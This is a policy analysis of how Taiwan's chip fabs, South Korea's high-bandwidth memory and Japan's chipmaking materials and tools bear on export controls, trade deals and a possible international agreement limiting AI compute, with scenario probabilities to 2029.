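The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so the two sign agreements through unofficial offices. In January 2026 these offices signed a deal on chips and investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* summarises its terms. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit for their suppliers and other firms. In return, the United States limited its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent.

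The deal also covers future chip duties under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying these duties. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. For a plant designed to make 40,000 wafers a month, that is 100,000 wafers a month during construction and 60,000 afterwards. The drop gives companies a reason to keep building.

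A second agreement, in February, confirmed the 15 percent rate. It needed approval from Taiwan's parliament, where the opposition has a majority, according to The Standard. Later that month the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the general tariffs did not authorise them, and Washington has been rebuilding them under Section 301, which deals with unfair trade practices. TVBS's *產能過剩301調查 對台課15%未達標恐飆25% 報告點名半導體* describes the proposal of 26 November, which again caps Taiwan's rate at 15 percent but lets Washington raise it to 25 percent if talks are unsatisfactory. Chips covered by Section 232 are exempt, and so are servers. A public hearing is due on 25 January 2027.

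American officials have asked for more than these documents contain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in January that the aim was to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. The 40 percent figure is in neither the Commerce Department's summary nor USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, which covers the February agreement.

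TSMC nevertheless added $100 billion in July to its American investment plans, which now total $265 billion and cover 12 facilities. It is also looking at sites in Texas, according to 張's report on its October earnings call, *台积电法说会*.

### Keeping the newest process at home

Taiwan's government also limits relocation. Under Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which parliament amended in 2025, companies need approval for large foreign investments, and officials can refuse those that would harm national security or the economy. Government policy sets how many generations foreign fabs must trail behind those at home. Officials first described the gap as one generation ("N-1") and, since November 2025, as two ("N-2").

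The N-2 rule has not delayed TSMC's plans so far. In mid-2026, Taiwan's investment reviewers approved a $20 billion transfer to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). But the rule may soon be tested. TSMC plans to start A14 production in 2028, and Wei describes A14 as a full generation after 2 nm. By that count, a fab making 2 nm chips in Arizona in 2029 would be one generation behind Taiwan, not the two the rule requires. If officials count A16 as a generation of its own, the gap is two, so the government can probably avoid a confrontation with Washington by counting that way.

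### What SMIC and Huawei can make

China's alternative to TSMC is SMIC, which makes Ascend AI processors designed by Huawei. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that a Huawei phone contained a chip made with a newer SMIC process, more advanced than SMIC's 7 nm generation but less advanced than TSMC's 5 nm process from 2020.

The gap in volume between Huawei and Nvidia is larger. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Many of Huawei's chips contained silicon from TSMC, which an intermediary ordered on Huawei's behalf until TSMC stopped the shipments in late 2024.

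Chris McGuire, a former White House official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire argues for strict export controls, and the estimate would be too low if SMIC has expanded faster than expected. Even if the true figures were three times as high, China could not replace what TSMC makes for American companies. China also has trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory for the processors it makes.

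### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000 for the idea that chips protect Taiwan. The argument is that China would wreck its own electronics industry by attacking, and that the United States could not allow the chip factories to be destroyed or captured.

The prospect of economic loss has become a weaker deterrent to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is political, and governments sometimes accept huge economic losses for political aims. Russia lost most of its gas sales to Europe after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. American controls have also reduced what China would lose. According to *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026), the Nvidia H200s that Washington licenses for China pass through the United States first so that Washington can collect a 25 percent duty.

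An attack that stopped TSMC would therefore slow American AI much more than Chinese AI. A Chinese leadership that expected the United States to gain a decisive lead might see the factories as a target. The main counterargument is that China would suffer in many other ways. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, and China would bear a large part of that.

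The half of the argument about Washington looks stronger, but US support is not guaranteed. Shalev reports that Trump had $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan on hold when he met Xi in May 2026. Many people in Taiwan worry that the Arizona fabs will make Washington care less about Taiwan. Given the timetable above, that is mostly a concern for the 2030s.

The American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader could not operate the factories anyway, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. This dependence makes capturing the fabs a poor motive for war, but it does not deter an attacker who only wants to deny the chips to others.

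### The South African episode

Taiwan has openly used chip exports to apply diplomatic pressure once. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had told Taiwan to move its liaison office out of the capital, Pretoria, and had downgraded it to a trade office. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that 47 products, including many kinds of chips, would need a permit before export to South Africa. The rule was to take effect after 60 days.

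Two days later Taiwan suspended the plan, saying South Africa had asked for talks. The restrictions never took effect, and the suspension did not settle the status of the office.

Taiwan's threat to restrict chip exports to South Africa quickly led to talks, and Taiwan lost almost nothing by making it. The restrictions would have done little harm, because South Africa buys few chips directly from Taiwan and could have bought more through other countries. South African officials also pointed out that their country supplies platinum-group metals that chipmakers need. Taiwan could not use the same tactic against the United States, which supplies its weapons and much of the technology in its fabs. It mostly follows American policy on China, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own export blacklist.

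### A supplier without a seat

Taiwan lost its place in the United Nations in 1971. It takes part in the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". It does not belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency or to the G20, where Britain wants to negotiate the Manchester Compact.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear plants show that Taiwan can take part in international agreements without formal membership. Taiwan also endorsed the principles of Pax Silica through a separate arrangement (*A Peace Etched in Silicon*, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026). Under an AI safety agreement, an inspection agency could sign a contract directly with TSMC, or Washington could pass on the agreement's obligations to Taiwan through the offices that signed their trade deals.

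These methods would get inspectors into the factories but would not give Taiwan a vote. Under the draft treaty described earlier, a council led by the United States and China could limit the world's output of AI chips. Chipmaking accounted for 20.7 percent of Taiwan's economy in 2024, so such a limit would hurt Taiwan more than it would hurt any council member. Taiwan would have a strong reason to object but no formal way to do so. If an agreement needed Taiwan's honest cooperation, its members would be wise to offer compensation, for example by guaranteeing TSMC orders for other kinds of chips.

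### Four trajectories to the end of 2029

The likelihoods below are rough judgements. Migration counts as significant once at least a fifth of TSMC's capacity at 3 nm and below is in the United States.

| Trajectory | Likelihood | Motive | Checking | Enforcement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production stays concentrated in Taiwan | 65% | Slight help | Help | Help, if Washington agrees | Help |
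| Production migrates to the United States | 25% | Slight harm | Mixed | Mixed | Little change |
| A blockade or war stops production | 5% | Severe harm at first | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Beijing gains influence without war | 5% | Mixed | Mixed | Harm | Harm |

**Concentration** is the most likely outcome because TSMC has already planned it. The company is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and has added another 3 nm fab in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028. Inspectors could then count most of the world's new frontier processors in one place and compare the totals with South Korean memory records. Halting chip shipments would also penalize a buyer quickly, slowing its growth within about two months. But Taiwan is unlikely to halt shipments to American developers against Washington's wishes.

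If Washington thinks an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely, racing is worth less to it (B and D are lower), and Washington needs less confidence in Beijing before it accepts limits.

**Migration** would become more likely if the third Arizona fab opened early, Texas got a fab or Taiwan relaxed its N-2 rule. The United States would then have much less fear of losing its chip supply, and so one less reason for restraint. Washington could count the chips itself, but Beijing would have less reason to trust the count unless its inspectors could enter American factories. Washington might allow that in exchange for American inspectors at SMIC, and Taiwan's status would matter less under such an arrangement. The United States would also gain more control over other buyers, and third countries would have less to withhold from it.

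A blockade or war could stop chip production even if no fabs were damaged, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. It generates almost half its electricity from natural gas and keeps only about eleven days of gas in reserve. The published assessments I give the most weight suggest that coercion short of invasion is more likely than an invasion.

US intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that China's leaders did not then plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable. In a survey published in January 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, only 27 percent of American experts and 17 percent of Taiwanese experts thought China could carry out an invasion, but most in both groups thought it could enforce a blockade.

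In the earlier example, in which the supply of finished chips stopped, a country had 110 units of compute after two years instead of 224. Such a halt would slow AI development even without an agreement. It would also end inspections and leave suppliers with little to withhold, while SMIC's share of new chips would rise. The two governments would have little interest in talks at first, though a frightening crisis can change that. The Soviet Union and the United States signed their first nuclear test ban in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

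**Beijing could gain influence over Taiwan without war** if Taiwan had a government that wanted closer ties, perhaps after the presidential election of January 2028, if the Chinese coastguard inspected ships bound for the island, or if Washington and Beijing struck a bargain over Taiwan's status. Friendlier relations alone would not give Beijing control of TSMC, because Washington could still cut off the company's tools and software, but Beijing would gain something closer to a veto over shipments. Beijing might then trust Taiwanese chip records more, but Washington would trust them less and would hurry to build fabs at home. If TSMC's chips also began to reach Chinese developers outside American licences, an agreement would lose its most useful penalty and a large part of its coverage.

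## South Korea and high-bandwidth memory

TSMC cannot finish an AI processor without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, sell about four-fifths of it. South Korean developers also train their own AI models, and the country has a law on AI safety. An agreement might therefore need South Korea both as a supplier and as a country whose developers have to follow the limits.

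### How memory makers build HBM

HBM starts as DRAM, the working memory in every computer. The maker prints DRAM chips on a wafer, fills thousands of tiny vertical holes in each chip with metal, and grinds the chips thinner than a human hair. It then stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base chip that controls the flow of data.

The metal columns running through the stack make room for far more data lines than an ordinary memory module has. The speed of a stack is

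gigabytes per second = data lines × gigabits per second on each line / 8

A typical server memory module has 64 data lines, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second, which gives about 51 gigabytes per second. A stack of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's B300, has 1,024 lines at about 9.2 gigabits per second each and moves nearly 1,180 gigabytes per second. A stack of the newer HBM4, which Nvidia's Rubin uses, has 2,048 lines.

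One bad layer can ruin a whole memory stack. If each layer is added correctly 97 percent of the time, 69 percent of 12-layer stacks work. At 90 percent, only 28 percent do.

HBM also takes more wafer than ordinary DRAM. Micron has said that HBM3E takes about three times as much per gigabyte. Data centres buy huge amounts of ordinary DRAM too, so the two products compete for the same production lines. When SK Hynix had trouble getting HBM4 through a customer's tests in 2026, it moved some capacity to ordinary memory, according to the research firm TrendForce.

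### Who sells it, and how far ahead

The HBM shares below are Counterpoint Research's figures for the second quarter, reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). The DRAM shares are TrendForce's, reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

| Maker | HBM revenue, Q1 2026 | HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | All DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% | 28.7% |
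| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20.6% |

The second-quarter HBM shares give a concentration score of about 3,900, the same as a market split evenly among 2.6 firms. That is a little below Akimitsu's 4,174, but SK Hynix lost share to Samsung and South Korea's combined share rose. Samsung may now be ahead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein put Samsung's third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion. Bernstein estimated these figures from regional export statistics, so the ranking is uncertain.

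Buyers have signed long-term contracts for more than half of SK Hynix's 2027 and 2028 capacity (Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). The company calls its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*). Customers are asking for more than twice what SK Hynix can supply, and some are considering 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones to stretch the supply.

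SK Hynix has been wary of customers' offers to pay for new production lines. Such deals could tie it to particular buyers and oblige it to charge lower prices, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026), a Reuters report. The company has little need for the money, since its operating profit in the third quarter was 80 percent of revenue.

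### Scarce memory and an exposed supplier

Dylan's first condition is that the leading power cannot easily replace the input. Micron is the obvious substitute, although it makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Its total DRAM sales were almost $40 billion in the third quarter, compared with Bernstein's figure of $16.3 billion for Korean HBM. Judging by these figures, Micron could perhaps replace much of the Korean supply by converting most of its DRAM lines to HBM. The comparison is crude because a dollar of HBM and a dollar of ordinary memory don't use the same amount of wafer. Micron would also need new stacking lines, which could take a year or more, and buyers of ordinary memory would have less supply.

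South Korea does better on the second condition, that a halt hurts the other side more. In the earlier example, withholding memory stopped the growth of compute after four months. During the halt, SK Hynix and Samsung could use much of the same wafer capacity to make and sell ordinary DRAM, which is also scarce. ASML has no comparable second market for its EUV machines. The main harm to the Korean companies would come from breaking long-term contracts with their best customers.

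South Korea is weak on the third condition, withstanding escalation. About 28,500 American troops help defend it against a nuclear-armed North Korea. Its memory plants need American tools, Dutch EUV machines and Japanese chemicals, whose export Japan restricted in 2019. China can also retaliate. In 2017, after the Korean company Lotte provided land for an American missile-defence system, China curbed tourism to South Korea and closed most of Lotte's Chinese supermarkets.

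Washington also limits what Korean companies can do with their factories in China. Samsung makes about 40 percent of its NAND, the flash memory used for storage, in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. These plants had waivers after 2022, but the companies now need licences that they must renew every year. According to *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2025 that it would approve equipment to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. Both companies are nevertheless moving to denser NAND, and it is unclear how much of this Washington has licensed.

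SK Hynix tried to bargain over these licences. Its American subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York state if Washington let SK Hynix ship more American equipment to Dalian. The extra output there would have helped pay for the American plants. The Commerce Department worried that the equipment would add capacity or improve the technology in China (Lee, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, 2026). By 4 December 2026, Washington had not granted the licences and Solidigm had dropped the New York plan (The Korea Times, *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say*, 2026).

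So a Korean company that makes the scarcest part of an AI chip, and was offering the kind of investment the Trump administration wants, could not get a licence for a less sensitive product. This suggests that making one scarce product does not automatically win concessions on another. The case is only a partial test of Korean leverage, because a falling NAND market gave Solidigm another reason to withdraw and nobody threatened to withhold HBM.

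### China without Korean memory

The December 2024 US rule on foreign chipmaking equipment also covers Korean HBM. It requires a licence for any stack with bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and an HBM3E stack has about 10. The rule does not separately restrict memory already mounted beside a processor, so the Nvidia H200s that the US licenses for China can contain Korean HBM.

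Samsung's rush of shipments in December 2024 gave Chinese chipmakers a stockpile of memory, but they now face a shortage. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarises an October Reuters report that Chinese designers cannot get enough advanced memory to raise output, and that memory bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent.

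China's best hope of replacing Korean HBM is CXMT, its largest memory maker, which has about 10 percent of world DRAM revenue. CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to Chinese designers, and in late October it expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips work, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, and in testing its HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3.

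Suppose a maker uses 10,000 wafers a month for HBM, each wafer holds 500 memory chips, and each stack uses eight chips. With no defects, it would produce 625,000 stacks a month. If each processor needs eight stacks, a 25 percent yield would supply about 20,000 processors a month and a 70 percent yield about 55,000. CXMT can make up for low yields by using more wafers, but it would lose sales of ordinary memory and need more lithography machines, which the MATCH Act would make harder to buy.

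CXMT can weaken the export controls without catching up with SK Hynix. Chinese buyers have no better legal source of HBM, so they will buy CXMT's even if it is poor and expensive. CXMT's yields should also improve with experience once it is producing at a steady volume.

### South Korea as developer and regulator

President Lee Jae-myung's government wants South Korea to be one of the top three AI powers. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build foundation models that reach 95 percent of the performance of the leading foreign models. It gives the teams chips and data, and drops the weaker ones after regular reviews. After the first review, in January 2026, it eliminated NC AI and the internet company Naver, whose entry had used a component from a Chinese model. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage advanced.

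South Korea started far behind the United States and China. Stanford University's AI Index counted one notable Korean model in 2024, compared with 40 American and 15 Chinese. South Korea's new models are much larger than its earlier ones. SK Telecom's has 519 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), not far below the 671 billion in DeepSeek's V3.

South Korea also regulates AI through its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to foreign companies whose services affect Korean users. The strictest safety duties cover models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, use the most advanced techniques and could cause serious, widespread harm. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

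The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is only 30 million won, about $23,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law is still useful for an international agreement because it already defines frontier models and has a ministry collect safety reports.

Korean developers could soon reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 processors to the Korean government and Korean companies. Ten thousand of them, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would reach the threshold in about four months. The leading American developers have probably far exceeded it, and they have more researchers and better training methods.

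### Four trajectories to the end of 2029

These likelihoods are rough judgements. The first trajectory means that buyers are still short of HBM in late 2029 and Korean companies still sell at least two-thirds of it. The second means that their share has fallen below two-thirds. In the remaining 30 percent of cases, supply catches up with demand and Korean companies keep at least a two-thirds share. The other two trajectories could occur alongside any of these outcomes.

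| Trajectory | Likelihood | Motive | Checking | Enforcement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stays scarce and Seoul gains weight | 45% | Slight help | Help | Help, if Washington agrees | Help |
| American and Chinese plants erode the position | 25% | Mixed | Harm | Harm | Slight harm |
| Seoul ties its exports to US controls | 35% | Slight harm | Slight help | Mixed | Slight help |
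| Korean models approach the frontier | 10% | Slight harm | Little change | Mixed | Harm, unless Seoul joins |

SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, though it has an interest in saying so, and earlier memory booms ended in gluts. To avoid another glut, the company is putting up factory buildings early but installing equipment only as demand appears, which should also keep supply tight.

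Continued scarcity would help most with checking compliance. Long-term contracts show who intends to build large clusters years before the clusters exist, so a government that could see the contracts would have an early list of sites to inspect. Customs records would also help. Bernstein can estimate each company's sales from public export figures, and inspectors with the full records could do much better. But they would have to follow the stacks through several countries. In September 2026, 22 percent of South Korea's HBM exports went to Malaysia, so comparing only Korean and Taiwanese records would miss a good deal.

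Cutting off HBM exports would also be a fairly quick penalty, and any country trying to build a cluster outside the agreement would need the same memory. Scarcity would slightly strengthen the motive to accept limits on compute, because each side gives up less when neither can get all the chips it wants. South Korea could not offer China renewed HBM sales as a reward without US permission.

More Micron plants in the United States would weaken Seoul's bargaining position, but inspectors could still count the memory stacks if Washington let them into the plants. If the Chinese firm CXMT succeeded in high-bandwidth memory, the effects would be much the same as those of mature Chinese lithography machines. An agreement would be harder to check and enforce and would cover less, but Washington might see less to gain from racing.

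South Korea already follows the American HBM rule in practice, so in the third trajectory it would adopt a matching rule of its own. Signs would include Seoul adding HBM to its export control list and Washington replacing the yearly factory licences with longer ones. Seoul might gain some discretion, as the Dutch did in 2024, and its customs officers could help trace smuggled HBM. But Washington and Seoul would then both have to agree to any offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese compliance, and Beijing would have less reason to treat South Korea as a neutral inspector. Beijing might also retaliate, as it did in 2017, and make talks harder.

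An agreement's limit on training compute determines how close Korean models must come to the frontier before Seoul has to join. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ training operations would probably cover the largest Korean models already, because they are close in size to DeepSeek's V3, which exceeded it. A limit of 10²⁶ might not affect any Korean developer for a year or two.

If a Korean model approached the frontier, the United States and China would gain less from restraining only each other. South Korea would be fairly easy to bring into an agreement, since its law already has the necessary definitions, and it could ask for a vote in return for its cooperation on memory supply. But it would also have a conflict of interest, because a government trying to build a national champion would be less willing to cut off memory to a data centre that its own companies were using.

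## Japan: materials, chipmaking tools and investment

South Korea's memory plants and TSMC's fabs in Taiwan depend on Japanese chemicals. About a dozen Japanese firms each lead the world market for one material or tool, though none is as important to the supply chain as ASML. The Japanese government has twice restricted exports of such products for political reasons.

### From bare wafer to finished package

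Shin-Etsu and Sumco grow large silicon crystals and slice them into wafers. In the fab, a Tokyo Electron machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over each wafer before lithography and develops it afterwards. The lithography machine takes its pattern from a plate called a mask. Hoya makes many of the blank plates, and Lasertec makes the tools that inspect them for defects. Finally, a packager mounts the chip on a board in which film from Ajinomoto insulates the layers of wiring.

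| Input | Japanese share of the world market | Time to qualify a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist (Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu) | 90 to 95% | More than a year |
| Photoresist of all types | Over 70% | About a year |
| Silicon wafers (Shin-Etsu, Sumco) | About half | Six months to a year |
| Packaging film (Ajinomoto) | Over 90% | One to two years |
| Coating and developing machines (Tokyo Electron) | About 90% | One to two years |
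| Tools that inspect masks with EUV light (Lasertec) | Nearly all | No ready substitute |

The photoresist shares are estimates reported in TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) and Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*. The other shares are rounded industry figures from recent years, and most of the replacement times are rough judgements.

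If a photoresist supplier changes a raw material, Samsung and SK Hynix have to test the product again, which typically takes about a year, according to TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026). Japanese makers faced this problem in spring 2026, when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut supplies of naphtha, the oil product used to make their solvents. They could look for solvents in South Korea or China, but each change would require new tests.

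Photoresist is hard to copy because its makers have to balance sensitivity, sharpness and smooth edges, and improving one usually worsens another. According to *Trends in High-End Photoresists* (Murashige, 2023), EUV light knocks electrons loose in the film, and these make another ingredient release acid, which breaks up the surrounding polymer. This makes up for the weakness of EUV light but blurs the pattern, because the acid forms a short distance from where the light landed. Ingredient makers also need a separate reactor for each compound to keep impurities out.

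A rival process from the American toolmaker Lam Research could weaken Japan's positions in both resists and coating machines. It deposits the resist from a vapour and develops it without liquid, so layers made this way would need neither a liquid resist nor Tokyo Electron's coating machine. In 2023 Murashige expected chipmakers to take a long time to reach high yields with it.

### Many partial dependencies

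Suppose Japanese firms supply a share m of some input, and Tokyo stops selling it to a country that uses a share u of the world's supply. Producers elsewhere make the remaining 1 − m. If u is smaller than that, they could in principle supply the whole country while their former customers switched to Japanese goods. The halt therefore causes a lasting shortage only if

u > 1 − m.

Japan makes about half of the world's wafers, so it could not deprive a country that uses 20 percent of them for long, because other producers could fill the gap. They could not do so for EUV photoresist, since Japan makes at least 90 percent of it. In either case, the country would go short while its fabs qualified new suppliers.

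A fab needs every input, so many moderate dependencies can together cause more trouble than any one of them. If a fab had to replace five Japanese products, and each replacement independently had an 80 percent chance of qualifying within a year, the chance that all five would qualify in that time would be about 33 percent.

A halt would also cost Japan little compared with the harm it would cause. According to SEMI (2026), an industry association, the world spent $45.8 billion on materials for chip fabs in 2025. SK Hynix alone made a larger operating profit in the third quarter of 2026.

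But Tokyo would have to get a dozen companies to give up sales, and they might not win the customers back, because a chipmaker that has spent a year qualifying a new supplier has little reason to return to the old one. A government that relies on a single monopoly has only one company to manage, and that company's customers have nowhere else to go.

### The 2019 controls on South Korea

On 1 July 2019, Japan's trade ministry announced that exporters would need individual licences to sell three chemicals to South Korea. These were photoresist for EUV machines, hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning wafers, and fluorinated polyimide for flexible screens. Until then, one licence had covered up to three years of shipments. Tokyo cited security concerns, but most observers saw the move as a response to South Korean court rulings that Japanese companies must compensate wartime forced labourers.

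Samsung asked its suppliers to hold at least 90 days' stock of Japanese materials. The Korean company Soulbrain began making high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and the American company DuPont agreed to build a photoresist plant in South Korea. Korean trade figures show how much buyers moved away from Japan:

| Chemical | Share of Korean imports from Japan, 2018 | Share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42% | 8% |
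| EUV photoresist | 93% | 77% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | 33% |

Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported a halt in production. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride, the easiest of the three materials to replace, lost most of their Korean sales. The figures probably overstate the move away from Japanese photoresist, because some of the new supply came from a Belgian plant that JSR part-owned. Digital Today also reports that South Korea's dependence on Japan is rising again as Korean chips become more advanced.

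South Koreans retaliated by boycotting Japanese goods, and Japan's beer exports to the country fell to zero in October 2019. Seoul also came close to ending an intelligence-sharing pact with Tokyo. Asia Times notes that Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed compensating the labourers from a Korean fund. The controls may have contributed to that offer, but the link is weak because the offer came nearly four years later and after a change of government.

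### The 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment

In 2023 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment alongside the United States and the Netherlands. Since July of that year, exporters have needed a licence to send 23 types anywhere except 42 partner countries. The rule covers some of the cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography machines that Tokyo Electron, Screen and Nikon make. It does not name China, but China was the main market it affected.

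Chinese orders for equipment outside the limits surged, as they had at ASML. China bought almost half of Tokyo Electron's chipmaking equipment in the spring of 2024. Fuller (2023), a scholar of China's chip industry, thought that loose American licensing had allowed SMIC to progress until then, and that the Dutch and Japanese controls might make further progress substantially harder. SMIC has since moved beyond its 7 nm process, so the controls have at most slowed it down.

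ASML argues that export controls push China to build its own machines, but CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that Beijing set targets for replacing imports in 2015, years before the controls. Even with those targets, Chinese fabs kept buying Japanese machines for as long as they could.

The MATCH Act would put Tokyo under the same pressure as The Hague to tighten its rules further.

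### The dispute with China

On 7 November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a crisis over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would allow Japan to use military force. Beijing responded with a ban on Japanese seafood, a warning to tourists and a series of trade measures:

- In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It did not specify the items, according to Chavez (2026), in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*.
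- By June it was holding back tungsten and rare earths, as The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) describes.
- On 29 June it barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).
- In September it began to demand deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit silicon films. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, name Shin-Etsu among the companies affected.

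Toolmakers use yttrium oxide to protect the inside of etching machines. Chinese exports of it to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same period of 2026, according to *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026).

The Japanese government has not announced a cut-off of its own. In late 2025, rumours spread that Japanese companies had stopped sending photoresist to China. TrendForce reports that the rumours may have started when Shin-Etsu restricted supplies to smaller Chinese fabs because it was short of capacity for one type of photoresist.

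An actual cut-off of Japanese photoresist would hurt China quickly. Chinese companies supplied less than 1 percent of the two main types used in DUV machines, according to a Chinese estimate cited by TrendForce (2026). Estimates of the photoresist's shelf life range from three months to a year, which rules out large stockpiles. In 2021, a temporary pause at Shin-Etsu reportedly reduced SMIC's efficiency by about 20 percent.

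China and Japan have mostly restricted trade they can do without. China's measures cover minerals it exports and a gas that its own firms also make, while Japan has kept selling photoresist to China. Jiji Press's *Japan, China Shifting to Selective Economic Dependence* (2026) describes the two countries as reducing risks while looking for new business, and cites a Chinese broker's view that China's chip industry is far from ending its dependence on Japan. In a PwC Japan survey in October 2026, 49 percent of companies planned to maintain their operations in China, up from 39 percent a year earlier.

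Donald Trump asked Xi Jinping in September to lift the export controls, according to Japan Today's *Trump urged Xi to mend ties with Japan, lift export controls*. In November Takaichi attended a summit in Shenzhen but held no one-on-one talks with Xi. She said Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed (Reuters' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026)).

### Rapidus, SoftBank and Noetra

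Japan is also trying to gain a place in chip manufacturing, AI investment and AI models.

Rapidus, a state-backed company founded in 2022, aims to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM. Its pilot line opened in April 2025. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had about 60 potential customers but no firm order for large volumes.

In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company had working transistors but was having trouble with memory cells. Processors contain huge numbers of these small, dense cells, so they are a demanding test of a new process. Rapidus still plans to start production between October 2027 and March 2028, but only of standard chips. It has delayed its chips for AI data centres until fiscal 2028 or later, according to a Nikkei Asia report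 cited by Faisal (2026) in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*. Rapidus says growing customer demands have slowed work on its more complex design kit.

The yield formula from the discussion of TSMC gives another reason to start with small chips. If a new process had 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61 percent of 1-square-centimetre chips would work, but fewer than 2 percent of 8-square-centimetre AI processors would.

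SoftBank, a private investment group, has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI and owns about 13 percent of it (每经网, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*, 2026). It also controls the chip designer Arm and invests in American data centres and power supply. In the three months to September it lost 1.1 trillion yen ($7 billion) (Kageyama, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, 2026). Its half-year losses included 597.2 billion yen after a review of power-generation equipment in the United States (日本時事新聞, *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失*, 2026).

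These investments give the Japanese government little leverage over OpenAI. The government does not control SoftBank, and SoftBank's 13 percent stake does not let it order OpenAI to slow down. SoftBank also borrowed to pay for its latest $10 billion instalment, so it has a strong financial interest in OpenAI's growth.

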